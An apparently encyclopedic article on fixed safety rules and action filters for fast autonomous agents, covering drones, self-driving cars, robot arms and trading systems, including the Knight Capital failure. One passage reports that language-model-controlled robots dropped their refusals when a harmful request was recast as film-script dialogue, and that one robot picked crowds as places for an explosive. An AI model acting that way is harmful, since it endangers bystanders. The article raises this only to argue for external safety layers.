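# Hard-coded behavioural constraints in agents that act too fast to deliberate

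## Agents that must act before they can reason

A hard-coded behavioural constraint is a limit that people set on an autonomous machine's behaviour before it starts to run. For example, a delivery drone may have a rule to swerve when an object comes within a set distance, and a trading program may have a cap on the size of its orders. These constraints matter most in machines that act within fractions of a second. Humans can't intervene that quickly, and the machine's own software often has no time to evaluate the action, so safeguards against harm must already be in place.

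In artificial intelligence, an *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include drones, self-driving cars, robot arms, flight computers and trading programs. The agent's *policy* is the function, often a neural network, that turns what the agent senses into its next action. The agent runs its policy in a *control loop*, in which it reads its sensors, computes an action, carries it out and starts again. A small drone may repeat this loop 200 times a second. One recent type of policy is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements.

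*Deliberation* means using reasoning or search to work out and compare possible actions at the time of acting. A chess program deliberates over each move, whereas a thermostat switches the heating on when the temperature drops below a set point. A *constraint* is a condition on the agent's actions, or on the situations it may enter, that the agent is meant never to break.

### The deadline

The *deadline* is the time from the moment at which the agent's sensors could first detect a situation to the last moment at which an action can still change the outcome. The action must have had its effect by then, so the time it takes to carry out counts too. An agent has to act before it can reason whenever

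sensing time + deliberation time + acting time > deadline.

Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, worked out these quantities for a small four-rotor drone that uses radar to dodge thrown balls. To move sideways by a distance y with acceleration a, the drone needs √(2y/a) seconds. The drone must therefore start its swerve before the ball comes within a critical distance:

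critical distance = safety radius + closing speed × (reaction time + swerve time).

The safety radius is the smallest centre-to-centre separation that does not count as a collision. On the real drone, the reaction time, from first detection to the command to swerve, was 75 milliseconds (ms). Processing a radar frame took about 14 ms of that, and most of the rest was spent tracking the ball over several frames before the trigger fired. The swerve itself took 0.33 s. A ball closing at 14.6 m/s, the highest speed in the flights, covers about 6 m in the roughly 0.4 s needed to react and swerve. The drone got out of the way in all 20 tethered indoor flights and all 39 outdoor manoeuvres.

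Drones sometimes have more time to react. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a camera system that lets a drone avoid other aircraft. It can reliably detect a six-rotor drone at 287 m and a larger winged one at 525 m, which leaves 14 s and 13 s respectively to react when the two aircraft fly head-on. These deadlines are about thirty times longer than the 0.4 s that the radar drone needs. The deadline therefore depends on the situation as well as the machine, and the same agent can have time to deliberate about some hazards but not others.

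### What a large model costs in metres

Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, gives the arithmetic for a drone with a VLA as its policy. Most VLAs produce their output as a chatbot does, one token (a small unit of text or, here, of movement) after another. Each token takes a full pass through the network, and for each pass the computer must read every one of the network's parameters out of memory. On a small onboard computer this reading alone sets a minimum time:

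minimum time = number of passes × number of parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth.

Lee's example is a 6-gigabyte model, with 3 billion parameters at two bytes each, running on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a board made for robots. The board's memory delivers 68 gigabytes a second, and each pass reads the whole model from memory, so one pass takes at least 88 ms. A velocity command consists of four numbers, three for the direction and speed of flight and one for the rate of turn, so it needs four passes and at least 0.35 s. Many policies plan a short sequence of commands at once. A sequence of 16 takes 64 passes, or 5.6 s, and in that time a drone flying at 5 m/s travels 28 m. Lee calls these figures optimistic because they leave out computation time and assume that no other program needs the memory.

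The model in this example translates a picture and an instruction into a command without deliberating, and even that takes too long. If it wrote out some reasoning first, each token would add 88 ms. A hundred tokens, or a few sentences, would add 8.8 s, and the drone would fly 44 m before the model began on the command.

The gap between the speed required and the speed achieved is even wider for walking robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models that directly controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. Real-time control would have required about 83 commands a second. The models managed between 0.2 and 0.4, even when they answered without reasoning first, so they were at least 200 times too slow. The researchers had to pause the simulator between calls to find out whether the models could choose sensible movements.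 The pause made much less difference with a robot arm fixed to a base, since the arm does not fall over while it waits for the next command. Drones have a similar problem to walking robots. Lee points out that a drone "cannot pause in free space", so its controller needs a safe action ready at every moment.

### Whether faster hardware removes the problem

The same Jetson board has a faster setting, at 102 gigabytes a second, which brings one pass down to 59 ms, one command to 0.24 s and the 16-step sequence to 3.8 s, or 19 m of flight. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two would halve these times and the distance. Berman and colleagues expect models to keep getting faster. When the deadline is 14 s, as it can be between two aircraft, a model of this size could already do some reasoning in time.

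For short deadlines the gain is smaller than it looks, because computing takes up only part of the total time. A drone that detects an obstacle head-on at 8 m, has to stay 0.8 m away from it and can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s² needs 0.4 s to swerve, by Mandaokar and Rinner's formula. The table adds their 75 ms reaction time, then the time Lee's 3-billion-parameter model would need, and gives the highest closing speed at which the drone can still keep that distance.

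| What happens before the swerve begins | Time taken | Highest closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (an infinitely fast sensor and computer) | 0 s | 18.0 m/s |
| Radar detection and a simple trigger | 0.075 s | 15.2 m/s |
| The same, then one model command (102 GB/s memory) | 0.31 s | 10.1 m/s |
| The same, then one model command (68 GB/s memory) | 0.43 s | 8.7 m/s |
| The same, then 100 tokens of reasoning and one command (102 GB/s memory) | 6.2 s | 1.1 m/s |

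Memory that is 50% faster raises the drone's top safe speed by 1.4 m/s. Beyond 18 m/s, faster computing does not help because the drone cannot move its mass out of the way in time. Mandaokar and Rinner found the same limit when they compared sensors. For a drone that can see only 2 m ahead, cutting the sensor's delay from 26 ms to 7 ms raises the top safe speed from 3.38 m/s to 3.49 m/s. They conclude that detection range, a good estimate of the obstacle's speed and the drone's agility matter more than sensor delay.

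In some settings faster hardware shortens the deadline itself. Financial trading is the clearest case, because the deadline is however long a competitor takes to act. Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied trading programs competing over two securities that track the same American share index. When the price of one moved, a program could profit by trading the other before its price caught up. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, reports that the median length of these opportunities fell from 97 ms in 2005 to 7 ms in 2011, while the profit in them stayed constant. Every firm had bought faster equipment without gaining any time to think. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, later examined nine weeks of messages to the London Stock Exchange from 2015. In the most common kind of race the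 winner beat the next program by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and an average share in the exchange's main index had 537 races a day.

Cramton and colleagues propose to fix this by changing the market. An exchange would collect orders and process them together, for example every tenth of a second, so that a lead of a few microseconds would almost never matter. This works because an exchange can rewrite its own rules. Nobody can rewrite the physics of a thrown ball, although a drone's operator can get a similar effect by flying more slowly.

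Being fast is also different from being on time. Stankovic, Son and Hansson (1999), in *Misconceptions About Real-Time Databases*, make this point about computer systems in general. Fast computing lowers the average response time, but a real-time system has to meet each individual deadline, and they argue that better hardware alone cannot ensure this. A model that answers in 50 ms on average but occasionally takes 500 ms will miss the deadlines that fall on its slow answers. Stankovic and colleagues add that a computation on an out-of-date reading is wrong however quickly it finishes.

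Better hardware lets an agent reason about more situations, but others still leave it too little time. People also tend to use the time they gain to fly faster or trade sooner.

### Reflexes and layers

The simplest way to meet a short deadline is to leave deliberation out. A *reflex agent* maps only its current sensor readings straight to an action. The textbook chapter *Designing Agents*, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, calls this a purely reactive system and places it at one extreme of agent design. At the other extreme is an agent that ignores its sensors and reasons entirely from memory and a model of the world. The reflex agent is fast, but it has no memory, so if its sensor loses a wall for a moment, it acts as if the wall were not there.

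Robot builders turned to reflexes after an approach based on planning failed. Until about 1985, most of them used a scheme called sense-plan-act, in which the robot built a model of its surroundings, planned from the model and then executed the plan. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two problems with this scheme. Planning took so long that the world could change in the meantime and make the plan useless. And when one step had an unexpected outcome, the robot could carry on with the remaining steps even though they no longer suited the situation, so researchers had to chase robots that had made a wrong turn and press their emergency stop buttons.

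*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) proposes building a robot's controller in layers, each of which connects sensors to motors on its own. The lowest layer, level 0, only avoids contact with objects. Level 1 makes the robot wander, level 2 makes it head for distant places that look reachable, and higher levels build maps and make plans. All the layers run at the same time. A higher layer takes control by replacing the signals that pass through a lower one, which Brooks calls suppression. If the higher layer has nothing ready in time, the lower layer's signals go through and the robot still does something sensible, though it loses some progress.

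Brooks's approach had limits. Gat notes that there is no record of its most ambitious robot, built to collect soda cans from offices, completing the whole task without a mistake. A three-part compromise became standard. A controller runs simple behaviours, such as following a wall, and must finish each step within a short, fixed time. A deliberator plans slowly enough that the robot may switch behaviours several times before getting an answer. A sequencer between them picks which behaviour the controller should run now. Gat also recommends that the controller's programs detect when they have failed, since they sometimes will on a real robot.

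*Hierarchical Control*, another chapter of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, describes the same arrangement with any number of layers. Each layer treats the ones below it as if they were the robot's body, sending them commands and receiving a simplified picture of the world. The lower layers run faster and look less far ahead. The reason is the deadline condition. Strategic reasoning takes longer than the time available to avoid an obstacle, as Poole and Mackworth (2023) explain in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 2.2*. Many current robots keep this division, with a large model above and a small, fast policy below.

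### Deliberating in advance

An agent that does not deliberate while acting can still rely on deliberation done beforehand. The opening chapter of the textbook's earlier edition, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes the computation people do when designing an agent from the computation the agent does before it has to act and the computation it does between observing and acting. Only the last of these has to fit within the deadline. For example, getting a car-painting robot's movements exactly right may take a great deal of work, but on the production line the robot only senses that a part is in position and runs through those movements. It would not detect that a different part had arrived, and it would have no suitable response if it did.

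The radar drone works on the same principle. Its engineers derived the critical distance on paper and used it to derive a trigger rule. The drone swerves when the predicted distance to the obstacle falls below the safety radius plus the closing speed times a fixed time budget. The budget must cover both the reaction and the swerve, and the engineers set it at 1.5 s, more than three times what the drone needs. In flight, the software predicts a distance and compares it with the threshold, which already accounts for inertia and delay.

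Some researchers in the 1980s tried to store every decision in advance, using what they called universal plans, which list every state the robot could be in and the right action for each. Gat accepts that clever encoding makes this feasible in narrow domains, but he raises two objections. A robot often cannot tell which state it is in, especially when something unexpected happens. A table based only on the present state also ignores the robot's history, which often contains useful information. The first objection applies to any stored decision. Whoever makes the decision in advance has plenty of time to think but must guess which situations will come up, and the agent that can see the actual situation has no time to think about it.

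Constraints on fast agents take three main forms. A *fixed rule* is a constraint that people write into code or circuitry and that the agent cannot change while running. A *filter* is a separate component that checks each action the policy proposes, then passes, corrects or replaces it; Lee's drone uses one. A *trained reflex* is constrained behaviour that the agent learned in training and carries out without deliberation. It is stored in the policy's weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

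### Three senses of "hard"

People call all of these constraints "hard" or "hard-coded", but they can mean different things. A constraint may be *overriding*, meaning the agent never trades it against its task. It may be *unchangeable*, meaning nothing can alter it while the agent runs. Or it may be *guaranteed*, meaning the harm it is there to prevent does not happen. It is easy to confuse these meanings, for instance by assuming that a constraint cannot fail because nobody can switch it off.

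A small delivery robot in *Hierarchical Control* shows that a constraint can override an agent's goal without preventing every collision. The robot travels around a building and can steer but not stop. It has a single whisker that points forward and 30 degrees to the right. At every step, its program first checks the whisker. If the whisker is touching something, the robot turns left, however urgent the delivery. Otherwise, the program steers according to the robot's destination. An obstacle on the robot's left never touches the whisker, so the robot can drive straight into it. Checking the whisker first also does not protect the rule from being replaced. In the three-part design that Gat describes, the sequencer swaps the controller's behaviours while the robot is running, and it could swap this one for another that has no whisker check.

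Brooks's team debugged level 0, the layer that avoids objects, and never altered it as they added layers on top. Those higher layers can still suppress its output and substitute their own commands, so the robot can hit an obstacle even if its avoidance program is flawless. Gat quotes one of the early critics, Hartley, who had worked with the design and objected that "sometimes the low level should override higher levels." Level 0 also can't guarantee avoidance on its own. Robots of this type that steer by ultrasound can collide with a smooth surface because it reflects the sound away and the sensor registers open space.

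A guarantee without the other two properties is easy to construct. Suppose that the delivery robot's planner has an accurate map on which nothing moves. It adds 1 penalty point for every step and 1,000 for a collision, then picks the route with the lowest total. If every trip has a collision-free route of at most 200 steps, the planner will never choose a collision, because some safe route always totals at most 200 points and any route with a collision totals at least 1,000. The planner still treats a collision as a penalty to be weighed against time, and an operator could cut that penalty to 500 in the middle of a trip without making the robot any less safe. The guarantee depends on these numbers and the map, so it no longer holds if someone leaves a trolley in the corridor.

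Every guarantee about a physical machine holds only under certain conditions. As *Foundations of Computational Agents* puts it, "the proof is only as good as the model." Mandaokar and Rinner's formula ensures that the drone clears the ball if the closing speed stays constant and the drone's full sideways acceleration is available at the moment of the command. A gust of wind could break either condition. Other designers promise less. The filter on Lee's drone is ordinary code with no learned parts, and it can overrule the policy at any step, but Lee states that it provides no formal guarantee.

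## Fixed rules written in advance

People who write a fixed rule choose a few quantities that the agent can measure, such as a distance or the value of an order. They set limits on them and choose a response for whenever a reading crosses a limit. They store the rule where the agent cannot change it, so that a fault in the agent's policy cannot switch it off.

Giving fixed rules the final decision often requires separate hardware. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) worked with an industrial arm that accepts speed changes only through signals its manufacturer classifies as safe. Their software calculated how fast the arm could move, but it had to send the result through a separate safety controller.

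### The safe distance behind another car

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of fixed rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, with the aim that a self-driving car never causes a crash. The car may still be in a crash it cannot avoid, such as when it is hemmed in on a motorway and the car beside it swerves into it.

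The simplest rule applies to one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes hard just as the car behind is speeding up. The rule uses six quantities:

- v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the response time, from the moment the gap becomes unsafe until the rear car starts to brake.
- a is the highest acceleration the rear car may use during the response time.
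- b is the lowest rate at which the rear car will brake after that.
- B is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

During the response time, the rear car travels vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + ρa. A car that brakes at a constant rate r from speed s travels s²/(2r) before it stops. The rear car therefore needs another (v + ρa)²/(2b), while the front car travels u²/(2B). The gap has to cover the difference:

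d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)).

The zero covers cases where the front car is so much faster that the expression is negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 s, the rear car travels 10.4 m before it brakes and 57.8 m while braking. The front car travels 25 m, so the safe gap is about 43 m. The table shows how the gap changes when only one assumption changes.

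| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| Response time of 0.5 s | 43 m |
| Response time of 0 s | 25 m |
| Response time of 2 s | 106 m |
| Rear car always brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Front car may stop dead | 68 m |

The response time includes sensing and computing. A car that deliberated for an extra 1.5 s before braking would have to stay more than 60 m farther back.

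RSS also specifies how the rear car must respond once the gap is shorter than d. During the response time, the car may do anything except accelerate by more than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it must not set off again while the gap is too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never runs into the car in front. The car starts with a safe gap. When the gap shrinks to d, it is still just long enough for the response to finish without contact. The response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car, and the same argument then applies to the next dangerous moment.

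The proof assumes that the front car never reverses and never brakes harder than B. If B is 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², a car that kept the 43 m gap could hit it. Setting B very high removes that risk, but every car must then treat the one ahead as if it could stop instantly, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to choose the values.

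The proof also assumes that b is smaller than B, which ensures that the cars are closest either at the start or after both have stopped. The formula accounts only for those moments. Suppose instead that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, the front car brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s, and the response time is zero. The formula gives a gap of 6.25 m, but the rear car gains 12.5 m on the front car before their speeds match, so they collide while both are still moving. The paper suggests a higher b for robotic cars because they can brake better than human drivers. If an engineer raised b above B, the formula would give a shorter gap that no longer guaranteed safety.

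On a busy road, the car applies the rule to each neighbour separately and follows the strictest result. This keeps the computation small, and it works because the rules never conflict. If a rule also required the car to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates RSS as formal models and proves safety theorems for two cars travelling in the same direction and for two driving towards each other. In the second case, each car needs room to respond and stop. With the values above and a response time of 0.5 s, the safe distance is 136 m.

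### The safe distance between a person and a robot arm

Factories apply similar reasoning to robot arms that work near people. In *speed-and-separation monitoring*, the arm slows down as a person approaches and stops before it can touch them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out the method in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The current edition of ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), incorporates most of that specification. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) note that the distance formulas are now a binding part of the standard.

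The minimum separation is a sum of six distances:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is how far the person can move while the arm reacts and stops. S_r is how far the arm moves while it reacts, and S_s is how far it moves while it stops. C is how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

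*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small robot arm. The person moves towards the arm at 0.8 m/s, and the arm moves towards the person at 0.3 m/s. The arm takes 0.08 s to react and another 0.15 s to stop. In that time the person covers 18.4 cm. The arm covers 2.4 cm before it begins to slow down and, if it slows at a constant rate, another 2.3 cm before it stops. Adding 8 cm for reach and 2 cm for each of the two measurement errors gives a total of about 35 cm.

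More than half of that distance comes from the person's own movement, so it depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. A following car needs less room because the car in front travels some distance before it stops, but a robot arm needs more because the person may keep walking towards it. Bricher and Müller report that where no sensor measures the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s at separations above half a metre. At that speed, the same arm would need 53 cm.

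*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical installation. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed when both are clear and stops when someone enters the inner one. When someone is only in the outer field, the arm slows linearly as they get closer. If the inner field ended at 0.5 m and the outer one at 1.5 m, the arm would run at half speed when a person was 1 m away.

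Keeping these safe distances slows production. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that standard monitoring treats human speed as constant, so it cannot accurately predict how close people will come and stops the arm unnecessarily. Such a stop is a *false intervention*, in which a constraint acts although no harm would have occurred without it.

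According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition also requires protection against unauthorised changes to safety settings, as well as checksums, short codes computed from the settings that reveal when one has changed. But the ISO 10218 series covers only industrial robots. It excludes, among others, medical robots, household products and service robots that deal with the public.

### Limits on automated orders

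Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, requires brokers to check orders from trading programs against fixed rules before the orders reach the market. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the SEC document that introduced the rule, illustrates the risk with a program that can send 1,000 orders a second. If the program malfunctions and nobody notices for two minutes, it can send 120,000 orders. At 300 shares an order and $20 a share, those orders are worth $720 million.

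The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they seem to be duplicates. This check must cover single orders or a run of them over a short period. Each broker sets its own limits and ranges.

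Rule 15c3-5 is stricter about who holds the controls. With few exceptions, they must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The rule stopped some brokers from letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks, and others from accepting a customer's assurance that it had its own checks.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had been subject to the rule for about a year when its systems failed on 1 August 2012. In 45 minutes the firm built up positions that eventually cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

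The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones to send to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If anything activated the function after that, it would keep sending orders even when the customer's order had been filled.

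In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes/no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

On the first morning of the programme, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag activated Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the market, resulting in 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally ended up holding about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

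Several limits could have stopped this, but each was missing or ineffective:

- Knight's checks for mistaken orders came before the router. It had no adequate check on the orders the router itself produced, and nothing compared the orders going out with those coming in.
- A cap on prices did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.
- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a position limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. If Knight's positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.
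- The main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

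Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC 2013). A limit that triggered a response when exceeded, placed after the router, would have contained the error whatever its cause. But the Power Peg counter was also a fixed rule, and Knight's programmers disabled it by accident during routine maintenance. Nobody had attacked it, and the router had no learned model that could have overridden it.

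Brokers still make similar mistakes. *Market Access Rule*, a page of examination findings from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, describes firms that set unreasonable limits or exempt certain types of order from their price checks. Others lack procedures to ensure that a limit raised temporarily during the day returns to its old value.

### The case for keeping safety outside the model

The growing use of large models to control robots has renewed interest in fixed rules. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which robots controlled by such models refused plain commands such as "hit that person" but stopped objecting when the same kind of request came as dialogue for a film script. One robot dog picked out crowds as good places to leave an explosive device. Barez concludes that robots need safety layers that work even when the model is wrong, such as a physical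 emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

The case for such layers is that fixed rules are fast, people can inspect and test them, and they do not depend on the learned model.

**Speed.** The RSS formula takes a couple of dozen arithmetic operations, a negligible amount of work for any computer, while one pass through Lee's 3-billion-parameter model takes at least 59 ms on a small drone's board. A rule still can't be applied until its inputs arrive. Bricher and Müller's rule took its inputs from a camera and a neural network that located people, and the delay between a person appearing and the arm slowing down increased the required separation by as much as 1.4 m.

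Anyone who knows school physics can check the RSS formula, and *Slow Down, Move Over* shows that formal proof is possible too. Neither is possible for a policy stored in billions of weights. But inspecting a rule does not show whether every action passes through it. Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm met the SEC's rule, but they never asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

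Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare their approach with the usual method of driving test cars for long distances. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and argue that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles. Even then, a car that averaged one fatal accident per billion hours would have a better than one-in-three chance of finishing the test without one. The engineers would also have to restart the test if they changed a line of the driving software.

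A rule kept outside the policy avoids much of this. Engineers can retrain the policy without redoing the proof, provided the rule can always override it. They still have to test the rule's assumptions, such as how hard other cars brake, and check that the sensors are accurate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to check the sensors. The proof also assumes that the hardware and software work correctly. Knight's failure was a software fault, and one test of Power Peg in 2005 could have caught it.

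**Independence.** This claim is the most important of the four, and it is true only if the rule's inputs are also independent of learned models. Barez's protective zones depend on detecting where people are. A laser scanner can detect an object entering the zone without a learned model, but it cannot distinguish a person from a trolley, so the arm has to slow down for both. Bricher and Müller replaced the scanner with neural networks that recognise people or parts of their bodies. In a test with one worker and one screwdriving task, the best network cut the time per job by more than 15% compared with the scanner, and by up to 35% compared with running the arm at its lowest speed throughout. But one of the networks failed to detect people at all in certain poses. The researchers stress that their work is a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

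A better sensor can therefore bring back the dependence that the rule was meant to remove. The RSS design reduces this risk by having at least two independent systems detect each object, so that one system's mistake is not enough to cause a wrong response. This does not protect against false readings that affect every sensor at once.

The claim about speed is the most secure of the four. The other three are true of the rule itself, but a machine gets their full benefit only if its sensors are reliable and every action is checked against the rule.

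### What a fixed rule cannot express

A fixed rule can only use quantities that its designers thought of and that the agent can measure. Sometimes choosing a better quantity is enough to catch an error. Most of Knight's unwanted orders probably looked ordinary one at a time, but the router was sending them for customer orders it had already filled. A rule that compared the total of the router's orders with the total of the customers' orders would have caught the error.

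In other cases the data doesn't contain the information a rule needs. An unusually large order, for example, may be a typing error or exactly what the customer wants. Some brokers therefore use two kinds of limit, according to FINRA. A hard block rejects the order, while a soft block holds it until a member of staff has reviewed it. A soft block works for orders that can wait, but there is no time for a review when a drone is about to hit something.

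Fixed rules are hard to write for robots because the same movement can be harmless or dangerous depending on what is around it. ISO gives the example of two robots that do the same job, one handling a small hot metal bolt and the other a large box of paper tissues. The separation formula has no term for what the arm is carrying. Engineers can manage this in a factory because they know what each robot will handle and assess the risks before they switch it on, but nobody can list in advance everything that a robot tidying kitchens will handle.

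Barez gives a harder example, a robot pouring boiling water from a kettle. The tilt, flow rate and path of the kettle are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A limit on tilt or flow strict enough to protect the hand would also stop the robot from making tea. The designers could instead forbid pouring when a hand is within 20 cm of the spout. The robot would then need a reliable way to detect hands, probably another learned model, and it could not fill a mug that someone was holding out.

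## Filters that check each action before it is carried out

A filter sits between an agent's policy and its motors. In every control cycle it takes the agent's current situation x and the action u that the policy proposes, and it returns the action that the machine carries out:

executed action = F(x, u).

The filter may return the proposed action u unchanged, a corrected version of it, or a fallback such as full braking. The filter uses only the policy's output, so it works the same way whether the policy is ten lines of code or a neural network that nobody can interpret.

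A filter must check whether an action would make later harm unavoidable, as well as whether it causes harm immediately. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and lethal at high speed. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², it can stop within that metre from 4 m/s. At 5 m/s, no action can prevent the crash, even though the car has not hit anything yet.

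The *failure set* contains the situations in which harm has already happened, such as contact with the wall. The *safe set* contains the situations from which some sequence of actions can keep the agent out of the failure set permanently. The car at 5 m/s is in neither set.

A filter that keeps an agent inside the safe set at every step keeps it safe indefinitely. In any safe situation, at least one action leads to another safe situation, and the filter allows only such actions. The filter does not have to plan ahead while the agent is running, because engineers did that work when they computed the safe set. The four designs below differ in how they represent the set and in what they do at its edge.

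### Switching to a simpler controller

In a *Simplex* design, engineers pair the policy with a second controller simple enough to verify, such as one that only brakes. A switch leaves the policy in charge while the second controller could still bring the machine to safety, and hands control to the second controller just before that becomes impossible.

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller brakes at 8 m/s². The car needs 25 m to stop. If the switch checks every 0.1 s, and the policy may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² between checks, the switch has to act when 27.8 m remain. A switch set to act at 25 m could act one cycle too late, and the car would hit the obstacle. The 27.8 m figure comes from the RSS formula for a stationary front car, with the checking interval as the response time.

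Engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the switch. But the simple controller may rescue the machine from fewer situations than a better one could. For example, a controller that can only brake takes over while the car could still steer round the obstacle.

Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, describe what they call a last-resort filter. Its fallback is the safest action available, so the policy can keep control up to the edge of the largest possible safe set. At the edge, the filter takes over completely, whatever the policy was trying to do, and the change can be violent. Oh and colleagues compared a last-resort filter with one that makes small corrections earlier, using 83 human drivers in a racing simulator in place of the policy. The smoother filter was at least as good at preventing failures, and the drivers reported more control, comfort and satisfaction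 with it.

### Shields computed as a game

A *shield* is a filter that blocks or replaces any action outside the set permitted in the current situation. Engineers can compute the permitted actions for each situation by treating safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses an action, and the environment determines which of the possible outcomes occurs. The agent wins if it never enters the failure set. A shield must work for every possible outcome, so the game treats the environment as an opponent even when the hazard is inanimate, such as a wet floor.

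In a simple example, a small vehicle moves along a track divided into cells, with a wall at cell 0. At each step it can lower its speed by one, keep it, or raise it by one, up to a maximum of three cells per step. It then moves forward at the new speed. If that speed is above zero, it may slide one extra cell because the floor is wet.

The computation works backwards from the wall:

1. Mark every situation in which the vehicle has hit the wall as lost.
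2. Mark as lost any situation in which every action could lead to a lost one. At speed 2 and two cells from the wall, even braking leaves the vehicle moving at speed 1, and it may slide two cells into the wall. At speed 3, the vehicle is lost at three cells or fewer for the same reason.
3. Repeat. At speed 3 and five cells from the wall, braking may leave the vehicle at speed 2 and two cells away, which is already marked as lost. Situations with speed 3 and four or five cells are therefore lost too.
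4. Stop when a round adds nothing. The remaining situations form the safe set.

The shield permits an action if every possible outcome stays in the safe set. For this vehicle, the result fits in a small table.

| Current speed | Safe set begins at | Holding speed allowed from | Accelerating allowed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 1 | cell 1 | cell 3 |
| 1 | cell 1 | cell 3 | cell 6 |
| 2 | cell 3 | cell 6 | cell 10 |
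| 3 | cell 6 | cell 10 | already at top speed |

At speed 2 and four cells from the wall, for example, the shield permits only braking. While the vehicle is running, the shield looks up which actions are permitted, which takes almost no time. It is also as lenient as a safe shield can be in this game, because it blocks an action only if the environment could then force a crash.

The table grows quickly as the rules become more detailed. Cano and colleagues study limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A shield that works from position data has to store earlier positions to calculate these quantities. Jerk depends on four successive positions, but Cano and colleagues show that the shield needs to store only three, because the proposed action supplies the fourth. They also prove that fewer than three are not always enough. On a track with 100 positions,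 storing three instead of four reduces the number of histories from 100 million to 1 million. They reduce the computation further by solving for the speed limit first and discarding any history that breaks it before they consider acceleration.

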